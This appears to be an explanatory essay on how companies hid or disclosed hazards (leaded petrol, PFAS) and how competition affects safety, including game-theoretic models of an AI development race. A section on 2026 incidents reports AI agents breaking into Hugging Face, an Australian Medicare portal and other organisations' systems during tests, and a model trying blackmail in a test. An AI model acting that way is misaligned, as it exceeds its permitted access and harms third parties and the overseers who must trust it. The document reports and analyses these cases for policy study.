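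Companies can also influence the people who write the rules. Corporate scientists sat on an American committee that repeatedly recommended weaker limits on workplace benzene than the evidence supported. Even without lobbying, some officials had conflicting duties. During the BSE crisis, the British agriculture ministry was supposed to both promote farmers' interests and protect people from unsafe food. The economist Milton Friedman held that a company's responsibility is to increase its profits within the rules of the game. That is a much weaker defence of a company that has helped write the rules, or has hidden evidence that the people writing them needed.

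### Leaded petrol, 1921 to 2021

In 1921 researchers at General Motors found that the compound tetraethyl lead stopped engines from "knocking", which happens when fuel ignites too early. Alcohol also worked but promised much less profit. According to Environmental History's *Ethyl lead gas history*, the chemist Thomas Midgley calculated in 1923 that leaded petrol could capture a fifth of the market and earn about $36 million a year. The next year General Motors, DuPont and Standard Oil created the Ethyl Corporation to make the additive, and kept the word "lead" out of its name and advertising.

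Needleman and Gee tell the story from the critics' side in *Lead in petrol 'makes the mind give way'*, since Herbert Needleman was one of the scientists who later fought the industry. In 1922, the US Surgeon General asked whether anyone had considered the effect on public health. Midgley replied that General Motors had given the question "very serious consideration", although it had no experimental data. But he was confident that the average street would have too little lead for anyone to detect.

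General Motors then paid the US Bureau of Mines to test the exhaust on animals. Under the agreement, the Bureau had to write "ethyl" instead of "lead", even in its internal letters, and submit its drafts to the Ethyl Corporation for approval. Yandell Henderson, a professor of physiology at Yale, declined to take part because General Motors was paying. Soon afterwards he lost his contracts with the Bureau and with Standard Oil.

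In late October 1924 Ernest Oelgert, who worked with tetraethyl lead at a Standard Oil laboratory in New Jersey, began to hallucinate and ran around the plant shouting that people were coming at him. He died within days. Four of his colleagues also died, and another 35 had severe neurological symptoms. At least six more workers had already died at DuPont and General Motors plants. DuPont's workers called their plant the "house of butterflies", after the insects they hallucinated when poisoned. Managers blamed the men for being careless. The day after the fifth death at Standard Oil, the US Bureau of Mines published its finding that exhaust from leaded gasoline posed no risk to the public. Critics, including the dean of Harvard Medical School, objected that the Bureau had tested too few animals for too short a time.

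The deaths showed that the pure additive could kill workers, but they did not show that traces of it in the street would harm everyone else. *Dynamic Geochemistry of Tetraethyl Lead Dust during the 20th Century* quotes an April 1925 speech in which Henderson predicted that the poisoning would come on "so insidiously" that nearly everyone would be using leaded petrol before the public and the government noticed.

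On 20 May the Surgeon General brought both sides together in Washington. Robert Kehoe, a toxicologist speaking for the industry, offered to end sales if anyone could show an actual danger, but argued that nobody should give up such a useful product because of opinions. A doctor who had treated the poisoned workers wanted no leaded petrol sold until someone had shown conclusively that it was not poisonous. Nobody at the meeting had good evidence about low doses, so the outcome depended on which side had to provide it. Under Kehoe's rule the critics had to, although they had far less money for research, and leaded petrol would stay on sale while they looked.

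The participants hardly discussed alternatives, although the Surgeon General had intended to spend two or three days on them. In 1921 Midgley had driven a car fuelled by a blend of petrol and alcohol to an engineers' meeting and praised the blend's "tremendous advantages". After his company invested in lead, he and his superior denied that any alternative existed.

The Ethyl Corporation suspended sales while a committee of experts studied the question. The committee examined 252 men, including garage workers and drivers, and reported the following January that it had found no good grounds for a ban as long as there were proper regulations (Howell, Chesley and colleagues, 1926, *Report of Committee of Seven Recognized Authorities*). It also warned that longer exposure might still cause chronic disease and urged the government to continue the research, but the government never did. For the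 next 40 years the Ethyl Corporation and General Motors conducted and paid for all the studies of tetraethyl lead. In 1936 the Federal Trade Commission ordered competitors to stop claiming that leaded petrol was dangerous.

Kehoe directed the laboratory that did much of this work. He compared men who handled the additive with others in the same factory, found lead in both groups, and concluded that it was a natural and harmless part of the body. His critics pointed out that both groups had breathed the fumes. He then tested farmers in a remote Mexican village and found lead in them too, but he also found it in their food and utensils.

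The geochemist Clair Patterson exposed the mistake in 1965. Lead from the surroundings had kept contaminating his samples while he was measuring the age of the Earth, so he looked for its source. He and his colleagues used evidence that included ancient ice from Greenland to estimate that modern people carried about 600 times as much lead as their pre-industrial ancestors, which meant that a typical amount was not a natural one. The journal asked Kehoe to review Patterson's paper, and he recommended publishing it so that others could demolish it. Patterson then lost his research contracts with the Public Health Service and the American Petroleum Institute.

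For a study published in 1979, Needleman collected milk teeth from more than 2,000 children. Those with more lead in their teeth scored about 5 points lower on IQ tests, on average. The lead industry dismissed the difference as small. But if IQ scores have an average of 100 and a standard deviation of 15, lowering everyone's score by 5 points raises the share below 70 from 2.3 to 4.8 per cent and cuts the share above 130 from 2.3 to 1 per cent.

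By then the United States was already reducing the lead in petrol, partly for a reason unrelated to health. In 1970 General Motors announced that it would fit new cars with catalytic converters, and lead destroys the converters. In 1972 the EPA proposed a rule based on health, but according to *A Personal Perspective on the Initial Federal Health-Based Regulation*, the official who wrote it struggled to find scientists who would support it publicly. Between 1976 and 1980 the amount of lead used in petrol fell by half, and the amount in the average American's blood fell by 37 per cent. Other countries took much longer. UNEP's *Era of leaded petrol over* (2021) reports that 117 countries still used leaded petrol in 2002, and that the last of them, Algeria, stopped selling it in July 2021.

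The leaded petrol industry's main advantage was that it controlled the research on low doses of lead and could go on selling until someone else proved them harmful. Secrecy played only a small part. One Ohio health official who vouched for the "complete safety" of leaded petrol was secretly a paid consultant to the Ethyl Corporation, and he privately agreed with a colleague who wanted to stop public use, but everyone knew that lead was poisonous, and the newspapers had reported the deaths.

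### PFAS and the 39 documents

Secrecy mattered much more with PFAS, a family of synthetic chemicals that repel oil and water and hardly ever break down. Two American companies, 3M and DuPont, made most of the older kinds. DuPont used one of these chemicals, known as C8 or PFOA, to make Teflon.

Gaber, Bero and Woodruff (2023), in *The Devil they Knew*, compared what the two companies knew with what the public could have known. They read 39 internal documents, dated from 1961 to 2006, which the lawyer Robert Bilott had obtained by suing DuPont. They checked each document for six strategies that earlier researchers had found in tobacco and other industries. To find out what the public could have known, they searched a database of medical papers from 1940 to 2002. The search produced 595 results, only 66 of them from before 1980.

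| Year | What the documents show |
|---|---|
| 1961 | DuPont's chief of toxicology finds that Teflon materials enlarge rats' livers at low doses, and recommends handling them "with extreme care" |
| 1970 | A DuPont memo notes that C8 is highly toxic when inhaled |
| 1979 | Two dogs die two days after a single dose of a C8 compound |
| 1980 | A memo shared by 3M and DuPont compares the toxicity of C8 to that of table salt |
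| 1981 | DuPont has learned of birth defects in two of eight babies born to its workers, but tells employees it knows of no evidence that C8 caused birth defects there |
| 1990 | DuPont's laboratory links C8 to testicular tumours in rats |
| 1991 | A draft DuPont press release denies any known harm to people at the levels detected |

Two of the eight babies had eye defects, which was good reason to investigate but didn't prove that C8 was the cause. About 3 per cent of American babies have a major birth defect, so the chance of two or more in eight births is roughly 2 per cent. In addition, 3M had seen eye defects in the offspring of exposed rats. DuPont moved women away from C8 but presented this to its employees as a precaution.

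DuPont also reconsidered results it didn't like. In 1978 its doctor found that workers near the Teflon process had raised liver enzymes far more often than a comparison group did. The company had two laboratories retest the samples, each with a different definition of "normal". It adopted the more permissive definition and reported internally that there was no conclusive evidence of a problem.

Gaber and colleagues conclude that the companies relied more on "the production of silence" than on manufacturing doubt. They found no evidence in the archive that the companies paid for favorable research, but 39 documents are a small sample. *Guideline levels for PFOA and PFOS in drinking water* cites other internal documents that describe a plan to "command the science" on PFAS.

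Gaber and colleagues also claim that the companies knew C8 was toxic 40 years before the public health community did. That figure overstates the gap because it compares the companies' early tests on animals with the public confirmation of disease in people, which came in 2011. Other scientists published evidence of liver damage in animals in the 1980s, and 3M's own medical director reported in 1980 that fluorochemicals were building up in workers' blood, though he saw no ill effects. The gap was closer to 20 years for harm to animals, and longer for birth defects.

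American law required DuPont to tell the EPA about substantial risks. In 2005 the company settled the agency's claim that it had failed to do so, agreeing to pay $10.25 million and spend another $6.2 million on environmental projects. The $10.25 million was the largest civil penalty of its kind at the time, but the whole settlement equaled about six days of DuPont's revenue from C8, which was about $1 billion a year.

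### Reasons to disclose

Lawsuits have since become much more expensive. By 2017 DuPont and a company it had spun off had agreed to pay $670.7 million to settle more than 3,500 personal injury claims over C8. In June 2023 3M agreed to pay at least $10.3 billion to American water suppliers. A company that expects bills of this size, and expects to survive long enough to pay them, has a strong reason to investigate early and warn people.

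When Manville learned in 1986, after its asbestos bankruptcy, that its fibreglass might cause cancer, it labelled the product as a possible carcinogen despite its lawyers' reluctance. Nearly five years later, the evidence turned out to be too weak to justify the warning. Le Menestrel and Rode report that the company still benefited from its openness. This is a rare example of a false alarm helping the company that raised it, but Manville had just learned how expensive silence could be, and other companies may not do the same until they have had a similar experience.

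Businesses can also have a commercial interest in exposing someone else's hazard. Oyster farmers at Arcachon in France campaigned against TBT, a poison used in boat paint, because it threatened their oysters. French beekeepers campaigned against an insecticide they suspected of harming bees. Le Menestrel and Rode think such cases are a minority.

Some companies didn't know of the danger, including the makers of CFCs before 1974. A long delay therefore isn't evidence of concealment unless a dated record shows what the company knew. Most such records have come out through lawsuits, so historians know much less about companies that nobody sued.

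### Who told whom about the AI incidents of 2026

AI developers usually know more about their models than anyone else, because they test them before release and log the models' actions. Three incidents in 2026 show how quickly that knowledge reached other people. The dates for Hugging Face come from Fortune and from OpenAI's technical report, published in August. The dates for Anthropic, whose models broke into other organisations' systems during badly configured tests, come from Anadolu Agency.

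| Incident | When it happened | When the developer knew | Who told whom, and when |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic models enter the systems of three organisations | From April | By 30 July | Anthropic told the public on 30 July |
| An OpenAI agent enters Australia's Medicare statistics portal | 19 June, Australian time | By 12 August | OpenAI emailed the agency on 10 September, and the prime minister told the public on 24 September |
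| OpenAI agents break into Hugging Face | 11 to 13 July | 20 July | Hugging Face told the public on 16 July, and OpenAI admitted its part later that month |

Hugging Face announced the break-in four days before OpenAI worked out that its own agents were probably responsible. OpenAI could not have disclosed its part any earlier because it didn't know about it.

The Medicare case is the best documented, because the Australian government released almost 100 pages of emails and texts in November. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* sets out the timeline. (KBIA's *OpenAI's breach of Australian health department website prompts rebuke* (2026) reports that Prime Minister Anthony Albanese dated the breach to 18 July, but the documents date it a month earlier.) The public learned of the breach 97 days after it happened. For up to 54 of those days, neither OpenAI nor the Australian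 security agencies had noticed it. OpenAI then knew for at least 29 days before it told anyone in Australia, and the government took another 14 days to tell the public.

OpenAI attributed its part of the delay to "validating and investigating the facts", according to ITPro's *Australian prime minister says OpenAI took 'way too long'*. That may explain some of it, but OpenAI could have told the agency what it suspected while it kept investigating. It eventually sent an email at 2.42 in the morning to an address meant for tip-offs from the public. Staff saw the email the following afternoon, and it took nine days to reach the prime minister's office. Tom's Hardware's *Australian PM says OpenAI took 84 days to email agency* reports that Katy Gallagher, the minister responsible, admitted that staff checked the inbox only once a day and that it tended to attract hoaxes.

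On 16 September OpenAI published a framework for reporting cases in which its models had acted against the company's intentions, together with six such cases. OpenAI left out the Medicare breach. Tom's Hardware points to a rule in the framework that puts cases affecting third parties on a "Slow Track". Secrecy can protect a victim, because publishing a weakness before it is repaired invites others to exploit it, but this is no reason to delay telling the victim.

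The harm seems to have been small. The portal held aggregate statistics, and OpenAI found no sign that the agent had seen patients' records. Information Age reports that the incident was discovered only because OpenAI searched through billions of old test and training runs. A developer that never made such a search might have had just as many incidents and a better reputation. Counts of disclosed incidents are therefore a poor way to compare developers, and a regulator that punished every disclosure would give developers a good reason not to search.

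### Models the public never sees

The agent in the Medicare case ran on an internal model without the usual safeguards of OpenAI's public ones. Internal deployment is a developer's use of an AI model inside the company, before or without public release. Outsiders can't test such a model, and they usually hear about it only if the developer describes it or something goes wrong. Inviting independent assessors helps, but the developer still decides what they may publish, as Anthropic did with METR's assessment.

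Developers also withhold a lot of information about the models they do release. The Foundation Model Transparency Index, compiled by researchers at Stanford and other universities, scores AI companies out of 100 for how much they disclose. In its December 2025 edition the average score was 40, down from 58 the year before. IBM got 95, while xAI and Midjourney got 14 each. Companies disclosed least about their training data, the computing power they used, and what happened once people were using their models. The 2025 edition added new questions and new companies, so the fall doesn't necessarily mean that every company had become more secretive. The index measures only openness, so a high score doesn't show that a company's models are safe.

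### Where the comparison with tobacco fails

AI developers publish long reports on the dangers of their own models. Critics sometimes compare them to tobacco companies, but the comparison is wrong about what they say in public. Anthropic disclosed that its model had tried blackmail in a test. When OpenAI released its ChatGPT agent in July 2025, it announced that it was treating the system as able to help novices cause serious biological or chemical harm, although it had no definitive evidence that the system could. Cigarette packets carried no comparable warning until the law required one, and in 1994 the heads of seven American tobacco companies told Congress that they did not believe nicotine was addictive.

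These reports may also serve the companies' interests, but they give outsiders something specific to check and criticise. Outsiders learn much less from them about what the companies leave out. Each company chooses most of the tests and decides which results to publish, and few outsiders can compare its report with the raw data.

PFAS may therefore be a better comparison than tobacco, since the problem with PFAS was mostly that companies did not publish their findings. There is no good evidence that any AI developer is hiding a result as serious as DuPont's, but there was no public evidence against DuPont either until a lawyer obtained its files.

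### Laws that require reporting

Several governments have stopped relying on developers to volunteer this information.

| Law | Applies from | Deadline for reporting a serious incident |
|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | January 2026 | 15 days after discovery, or 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury |
| New York's RAISE Act | January 2027 | 72 hours |
| The EU's AI Act | August 2025, with enforcement from August 2026 | "Without undue delay"; a voluntary code sets limits of 2 to 15 days, depending on the harm |

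The California law also requires the largest developers to regularly send the state's emergency services office a summary of any catastrophic risks from models they use internally. The office can keep these summaries from the public. The EU's law is weaker on internal use, because it can exclude a model that a company uses only for its own internal processes.

What companies must report depends on what counts as an incident. California's definition covers deaths and injuries, catastrophic harm, and models that deceive their developer in a way that makes a catastrophe more likely. Breaking into a statistics portal without hurting anybody would probably not qualify. The maximum fine is $1 million per violation, which a company with $10 billion in annual revenue takes in within an hour.

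The Australian government plans to introduce its own AI safety legislation in 2027. OpenAI had certainly recorded the Medicare breach by 12 August. If the law had required it to report the breach within 72 hours of that date, the agency would have known 26 days sooner. No reporting deadline would have shortened the 54 days before 12 August, because OpenAI hadn't yet looked and so had nothing to report.

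## How competition makes firms take risks

Reporting laws can make a danger public, but they don't force a company to prevent it. Whether prevention is profitable depends partly on the company's rivals and on how much its customers can see.

### When care pays

Suppose a company that makes electric heaters is considering a better safety switch, which would prevent fires but cost *c* = $1 million a year. If every buyer could tell that the heater was safer, the company would win sales from its rivals worth *d* = $4 million a year in profit. But only a share *q* of buyers can tell, so the company gains *qd*, and the switch is profitable only if *qd* is greater than *c*. In this example, more than a quarter of buyers must be able to tell. If only one in ten can, the switch brings in $400,000 a year and the company loses $600,000 a year on it.

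Competition can make a company more careful or less careful. A company can win sales from its rivals if customers notice its care, whereas a company without rivals would have few sales to win, so even obvious care might earn it little. But care costs money, so a company that faces rivals and whose care goes unnoticed must charge more than a careless competitor or earn less.

Public concern mostly affects *d*, since frightened buyers will pay more for a safe heater. But *q* depends on knowledge, and even a buyer who knows exactly how heaters catch fire may be unable to see the switch inside a particular one. If nobody can tell the heaters apart, *q* is zero and the careful company gains nothing from buyers' concern, because they may choose the heater with the most reassuring packaging instead.

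Lawsuits also give companies a reason to take care. If fires would cost a careless company $700,000 a year in lawsuits, the net cost of the switch is only $300,000, and the switch pays for itself once 7.5 per cent of buyers recognise it.

### Crash tests

Car safety in Europe improved when *q* went up. Until the late 1990s, buyers could hardly compare how well two small cars would protect them in a crash. In 1997 Euro NCAP, a testing programme backed by governments and motoring organisations, began crashing new cars and publishing the results as star ratings. The Rover 100 got one star. Its sales collapsed, and Rover stopped making it within about a year, though it was an old design and might not have lasted much longer anyway. Carmakers complained that the tests were so severe that no car could earn four stars. Volvo earned four in July 1997, and Renault became the first to earn five in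 2001.

In 2002, Anders Lie and Claes Tingvall checked whether cars that earned more stars in laboratory crash tests were also safer on the road. Using Swedish accident records, they found that cars with three or four stars were about 30 per cent safer in collisions with other cars than cars with two stars or no rating. Carmakers had already been competing with one another, but the ratings let them win customers with safety.

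Carmakers still had little reason to improve what the tests didn't measure. In 2012 the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, an American organisation funded by insurers, introduced a test in which the front corner on the driver's side hits a barrier. Four years later it ran the test on the passenger's side of seven small SUVs that had earned its top rating, and only one did well enough to earn the same rating.

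### Emissions tests

Customers can sometimes judge a service well and still prefer a version that harms other people. In New York State, private garages test whether cars pollute too much, and a driver whose car fails may face an expensive repair. A garage that passes the car anyway pleases a customer who may return for years of servicing, while other people breathe most of the pollution.

*Customer-Driven Misconduct* (Bennett, Pierce and colleagues, 2013) examined about 28 million of these tests at 11,423 garages and other testing facilities. Facilities with more competitors nearby were more likely to pass a car, and more likely to lose a customer after failing the customer's car. Each additional competitor made less difference than the one before, but the effect continued up to the sixth.

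Bennett and colleagues consider it very unlikely that the result arises because garages cluster where cars are newer or better maintained. Leniency increased only where the neighbouring garages could take customers away, and it increased more for the cars whose tests were easiest to manipulate. These were cars built before 1996, for which an inspector measured the exhaust and could secretly test a cleaner car instead. Newer cars had a computer that reported faults. The data are observational, and a high pass rate can't show that any particular garage cheated. But earlier studies in California, Mexico and New York estimated that inspectors fraudulently passed between 20 and 50 per cent of the cars that should have failed.

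New garages were more lenient than established ones. They had few regular customers, and price restrictions kept them from attracting more with a cheap test. Garages whose customers were unlikely to leave responded less to competition. In the heater example's terms, *q* is close to one here but *d* is negative, because a garage that tests honestly loses customers. Telling drivers more about the garages would only help them find the lenient ones. The state would do better to send disguised inspectors or run the tests itself.

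### The Boeing 737 MAX

Airlines know a great deal about aircraft, yet they couldn't see everything that mattered on the Boeing 737 MAX. In December 2010 Airbus announced the A320neo, a version of its most popular aircraft with engines that used about 15 per cent less fuel. Boeing had been considering an entirely new aircraft. In July 2011 American Airlines, which had bought only from Boeing for years, ordered 260 aircraft from Airbus. Boeing quickly decided to put new engines on the 737 instead, which would be faster and cheaper than designing a new aircraft.

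The new engines were larger and sat further forward, which changed how the aircraft handled when its nose was high. Boeing added software called MCAS that could push the nose down automatically. The aircraft had two sensors that measured the angle of the nose against the oncoming air, but MCAS relied on only one at a time. Boeing wanted pilots of older 737s to be able to switch to the new aircraft without simulator training, and it had promised Southwest Airlines a discount of $1 million per aircraft if the airline's pilots needed that training. Boeing left MCAS out of the pilots' manual. In October 2018 a faulty sensor reading made the software repeatedly push down the nose of a Lion Air flight, and in March 2019 the same thing happened on an Ethiopian Airlines flight. Both planes crashed, killing 346 people in total.

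In 2020 the Democratic staff of the House Transportation Committee concluded that pressure to compete with Airbus's A320neo had led Boeing to cut costs and keep to its schedule on the 737 MAX. Boeing competed hard on fuel costs, price and training requirements because airlines could see those, but they had no way to see that a single bad sensor reading would activate MCAS, the software that automatically pushed the plane's nose down.

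Competition explains Boeing's hurry better than it explains the design. The second sensor was already on the aircraft, so using it would have cost little compared with the more than $20 billion the crashes eventually cost Boeing. American regulators had also delegated much of the safety approval to Boeing employees. And flying became much safer during the decades when Boeing and Airbus competed, partly because an air crash is so public that it can ruin a manufacturer's reputation.

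### A race in which safety costs speed

Boeing survived its mistake, and Airbus profited from it. Some researchers worry about a race to build very powerful AI in which a disaster would ruin the careful companies along with the careless one. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013; journal publication 2016) presents the best-known model of such a race.

In their model, several teams compete to build the first such AI. Each team has a capability *c*, drawn at random between 0 and a maximum *μ*, and chooses a safety level *s* between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). Its score is *c* − *s*, because precautions slow it down, and the team with the highest score wins. The winner's AI is safe with probability *s*. Otherwise it causes a disaster, which is worth 0 to everyone. Winning safely is worth 1 to a team, and a rival's safe win is worth 1 − *e*, where *e*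 is the "enmity" between teams. If *e* is 1, a team regards a rival's safe win as no better than a disaster.

Suppose there are two teams, with *e* = 1 and *μ* = 2. If neither knows even its own capability, each has a 50 per cent chance of winning. Cutting its safety by a hundredth would raise a team's chance by half a percentage point, but would also add a 1 per cent risk of disaster in the half of cases where it would have won anyway. The gain and the loss are equal, so neither team has a reason to cut safety and both choose *s* = 1.

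If each team knows only its own capability, *c*, it chooses a safety level of *s* = *c*/2. A team with low capability thinks it will probably lose, so it gives up more safety for a chance of winning.

If each team knows both teams' capabilities, the leader wins. To overtake it, the weaker team would have to set its safety below the leader's by more than Δ, the gap between their capabilities. Its payoff would then be at most *s* − Δ, where *s* is the leader's safety, compared with (1 − *e*)*s* if it accepted defeat. The two are equal when the leader's safety is Δ/*e*, and above that level the weaker team would do better by trying to win. The leader therefore chooses Δ/*e* to keep its rival from overtaking, or complete safety if the gap is large enough.

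| What the teams know | Leader's safety if capabilities are 1.6 and 1.2 | Chance of disaster in that race | Average chance over all such races |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 1 | 0% | 0% |
| Their own capability | 0.8 | 20% | 33% |
| Both capabilities | 0.4 | 60% | 42% |

On average, then, more knowledge makes the race more dangerous, but not always. If the capabilities were 1.6 and 0.4, a leader who knew its lead would feel secure enough to choose complete safety, while one who knew only its own capability would still choose 0.8. Armstrong and colleagues also found that when enmity is low and precautions matter a great deal for speed, it can be safer for teams to know everyone's capabilities than only their own, though the danger was always lowest when they knew nothing about capabilities, including their own.

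Adding teams usually makes disaster more likely. With five teams instead of two, the average chance of disaster is 60 per cent if they know nothing about capabilities and about 67 per cent in the other two cases. Less enmity lowers the risk. When two teams know each other's capabilities, halving enmity from 1 to 0.5 cuts the risk from 42 to 23 per cent.

The exact percentages don't matter much, since nobody has measured enmity or knows how much a precaution slows a team down. A more serious limitation is that each team chooses its level of safety only once, so no team can respond to what another does.

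### Racing and pacing

*Cooperating Against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models two companies that respond continuously by choosing a speed of development between 0 (a pause) and 1 (the fastest possible). Safety research and institutions also advance, at a steady speed *g* that is less than 1. There is no risk as long as the more advanced company stays at or below the level that safety has reached. Above that level, a disaster could end both companies' profits at any time. As the leader gets further ahead of safety, the hazard rate (the chance of disaster per unit of time) can rise but never falls.

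Racing means that both companies always develop at full speed, which is set to 1. In the simplest case, pacing means that both develop only as fast as safety advances, at speed *g*. A company's profits grow with its own capability at a rate *α* and shrink with its rival's at a smaller rate *β*, so both companies' profits grow faster if both race than if both pace, by (1 − *g*)(*α* − *β*). When the hazard rate is lower than this difference, both companies expect to earn more by racing, even after allowing for the danger, and pacing can't last forever.

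A company that slows down while its rival continues at full speed gives up more than it would if both slowed down, because the rival's capability continues to cut into its profits. It loses growth of (1 − *g*)*α*, so slowing down alone is worthwhile only if the hazard rate is higher than that. If *α* is 2, *β* is 1 and the safe speed is half the maximum, the hazard rate must exceed 0.5 for slowing down together to be worthwhile, and 1 for slowing down alone.

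| Hazard rate above the safety level | What can last |
|---|---|
| Below 0.5 | Racing only |
| From 0.5 to 1 | Racing or pacing |
| Above 1 | Pacing only |

In the middle range, both companies would be better off pacing, but neither wants to slow down unless the other will too. In one example from Fudenberg and Koh, a leading company that slowed temporarily while its rival kept racing would earn about 1.5 per cent less than if it had raced too. This small difference is enough to keep both racing if each expects the other to race. Faster safety research makes pacing easier to sustain because a company gives up less by slowing down. With *g* at 0.8, the thresholds fall to 0.2 and 0.4.

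This is more hopeful than the earlier model, but "low" and "high" describe the danger relative to the companies' profits, leaving out harm to anyone else. A hazard rate that is low by that measure could be appalling for the public. Even when pacing is possible, the leader keeps racing if safety has fallen far behind, because it would lose too much by waiting for safety to catch up.

### Why the models disagree about information

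Fudenberg and Koh also consider companies that can hide their progress for a fixed time, as an AI developer can with a model it uses only internally. A company that breaks a pacing arrangement can race in secret for that time. If the safe pace is half of racing speed, a company that hides its progress for six months gains a lead worth three months of racing before its rival finds out. The rival can threaten to race in response, but it would start too late to take that lead away.

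When the hazard rate is in the middle range, pacing lasts only if this delay is short enough. With the numbers used above, a discount rate of 3 and a constant hazard rate, the longest tolerable delay is about 0.09 units of time at a hazard rate of 0.6 and about 0.61 at 0.9. The units are arbitrary, but the comparison shows that companies can tolerate more secrecy when they have more to fear from a disaster. Pacing can last despite any delay if the hazard rate is above the upper threshold, but openness doesn't help if it is below the lower one.

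So secrecy makes the race safer in the older model and more dangerous in the newer one. The main reason, as Fudenberg and Koh (2026) point out in *Racing to Ruin*, is that the older model is static. A team that learns of a close rival can only decide how much safety to give up, because it has no later chance to reward the rival for restraint or punish it for cheating. In the newer model, companies see what their rivals do and can respond.

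Teams in the older model learn how close the race is, while companies in the newer one learn whether their rival is keeping to the agreed speed. Both kinds of information could affect real AI developers at once. A published test showing that two developers are level might make both hurry, while an inspector's report that neither has secretly sped up might reassure them.

Even information about what a rival is doing can increase the danger. In *Racing to Ruin*, companies can't restart once they have stopped, and each may suspect that its rival will never stop. If trust is low, the companies race until disaster strikes. If trust is moderate, detecting more quickly whether a rival has stopped can at first make matters worse, because each company prefers to wait and see whether the other stops. Stopping early becomes sensible again only when detection is fast enough. Fudenberg and Koh therefore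 don't treat transparency as a replacement for trust.

### Disasters that deter nobody

Both their models imply that companies become more cautious as the danger increases. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (Tan, 2026) argues that this no longer holds once a race is under way.

Suppose that whoever first releases a powerful AI system has a 50 per cent chance of causing a disaster that costs every company 100, and otherwise wins a prize of 20. Releasing first is worth 10 − 50 = −40 on average. If a rival would otherwise release the same system, holding back is worth −50, because the disaster is just as likely and there is no prize. The company therefore releases its system, although it would be better off if nobody did. If the disaster costs 1,000 instead, the two values become −490 and −500, and releasing is still better by 10 because the expected loss from the disaster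 is the same either way.

In Tan's model, a worse disaster widens the range of conditions in which companies go ahead despite expecting a loss. The argument depends heavily on the assumption that the rival will release its system regardless. If holding back would make the rival hold back too, or would give safety researchers time to reduce the risk, the company's choice would change the chance of disaster, and the disaster's size would matter again. Fudenberg and Koh assume that slowing down can do both, which is largely why they reach the opposite conclusion. Which assumption fits AI may depend on whether companies can watch and influence one another, and that could change during a race.

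Sharing the prize helps on either assumption. If each company in the example got 10 no matter which one released the system, none would gain anything by being first. Bova, Müller and Harack (2021), in *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause*, apply this idea to the 2013 model by having companies promise part of any enormous future profits to good causes. If the companies valued those causes as highly as their own profits, pledging half would have the same effect on safety as halving the enmity between them. Bova and colleagues find that companies would often gain by making such a promise. But a company that earned such profits might be powerful enough to break it.

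### An experiment with pairs

These models assume that companies calculate their interests correctly. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, Fernández Domingos and Han (2026) tested how real people behave in a simple race. In each round, two participants separately chose Safe, which moved them forward one step, or Unsafe, which moved them one and a half steps and had a higher immediate payoff. Each race lasted at least five rounds and then had a 20 per cent chance of ending after each further round.

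Unsafe choices gradually increased a participant's own risk of a setback if they won or tied. The maximum risk was 10, 60 or 90 per cent, depending on the group. The researchers registered two main predictions in advance: people would choose Safe more often when the maximum risk was higher, and a separate measure of each person's attitude to risk would predict their choices.

Neither prediction held. People chose Unsafe about equally often whether the maximum risk was 60 or 90 per cent, and their attitude to risk didn't significantly predict what they did. The researchers then looked for other patterns in 2,888 decisions by 338 participants. The clearest was that people were more likely to choose Unsafe if their rival had just done so. In the two fullest analyses, a rival's Unsafe choice raised the odds of an Unsafe choice by 80 to 90 per cent, other things being equal.

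The evidence about falling behind, which gave the paper its title, is much weaker. Among people who, like their rivals, had chosen Safe in the previous round, those who were further ahead chose Unsafe less often. The effect was barely significant in one of the two fullest analyses (p = 0.048) and not significant in the other (p = 0.113). Among people who had just chosen Unsafe, the estimates were slightly in the opposite direction. Fernández Domingos and Han describe these analyses as exploratory, and anyone who tests enough patterns will probably find one with a p-value just below 0.05 by chance.

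The experiment also can't show that competition made people less careful, because everyone had a rival and no comparison group played alone for the same payments. The setback hurt only the player who had taken the risk, whereas the disaster in the models is shared. The results do suggest that people respond to each other's conduct, which a model with a single choice leaves out. If people copy restraint as readily as recklessness, one player's safe choice could also make the other safer.

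### One company's restraint and a common rule

In *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, Gan (2026) tries to quantify how much one cautious company could achieve. The model covers the period from when AI can automate machine-learning engineering to when it surpasses human scientists in every field. Three companies divide their computing power among serving customers, safety research and research that makes their AI more capable. A catastrophe at any of them ruins all three, but a company that reaches that final level of capability earlier has a better chance of winning a commercial prize.

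| | Computing power spent on making models more capable | Length of the period | Chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three companies racing | 50% | 18 months | 75% |
| The same companies, with no prize for speed | 0.33% | 55 months | 12% |
| A common rule for all three | 0.06% | 69 months | 6% |

A company racing two rivals considers only a third of the danger that its speed adds, because the rest falls on the rivals, but it keeps the whole benefit of arriving early. It accepts another month of delay only if that cuts the sum of the monthly risks by at least 8.3 percentage points. Under a rule that binds all three companies, a cut of 0.25 points is enough, because none of them loses ground to a competitor by waiting.

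If one company alone slows to the level of the common rule, its rivals cut their research from 50 to 35 per cent of their computing power, and the chance of catastrophe falls from 75 to 57 per cent. This reduction is 27 per cent of what the common rule achieves. Most of it comes from the cautious company's own work, since the chance would have fallen to about 61 per cent even if its rivals hadn't slowed. But two of the three sources of danger remain, and the cautious company can't protect itself from them.

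A promise by all three would not last either, because each could gain by breaking it. Gan concludes that the White House Accord of September 2026, which provides for safety audits but sets no speed limit, would not slow the race. Publishing every research finding immediately would slow it as much as the common rule, because no company could get ahead. But companies that published late or kept some findings private would still have a reason to race, and foreign rivals could use whatever was published.

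The figures of 18 and 69 months are much less solid than they look. Gan took two of the model's inputs, the 18 months and the 75 per cent chance of catastrophe, from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, which had chosen them by judgement. Gan also assumed that racing companies would devote half of their computing power to making models more capable, then adjusted how much being early matters in the model until they did. The model produces only the figures for the other two cases, and those depend on these choices.

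Gan reports how the results change with some of the inputs. If the racing companies face a 25 per cent chance of catastrophe, a common rule reduces it to 3.8 per cent, so there is much less to gain. If the period lasts 36 months under racing, it lasts 84 under a common rule. If racing would take less than about 13 months, the companies don't choose the assumed level of research, however much or little they value being early.

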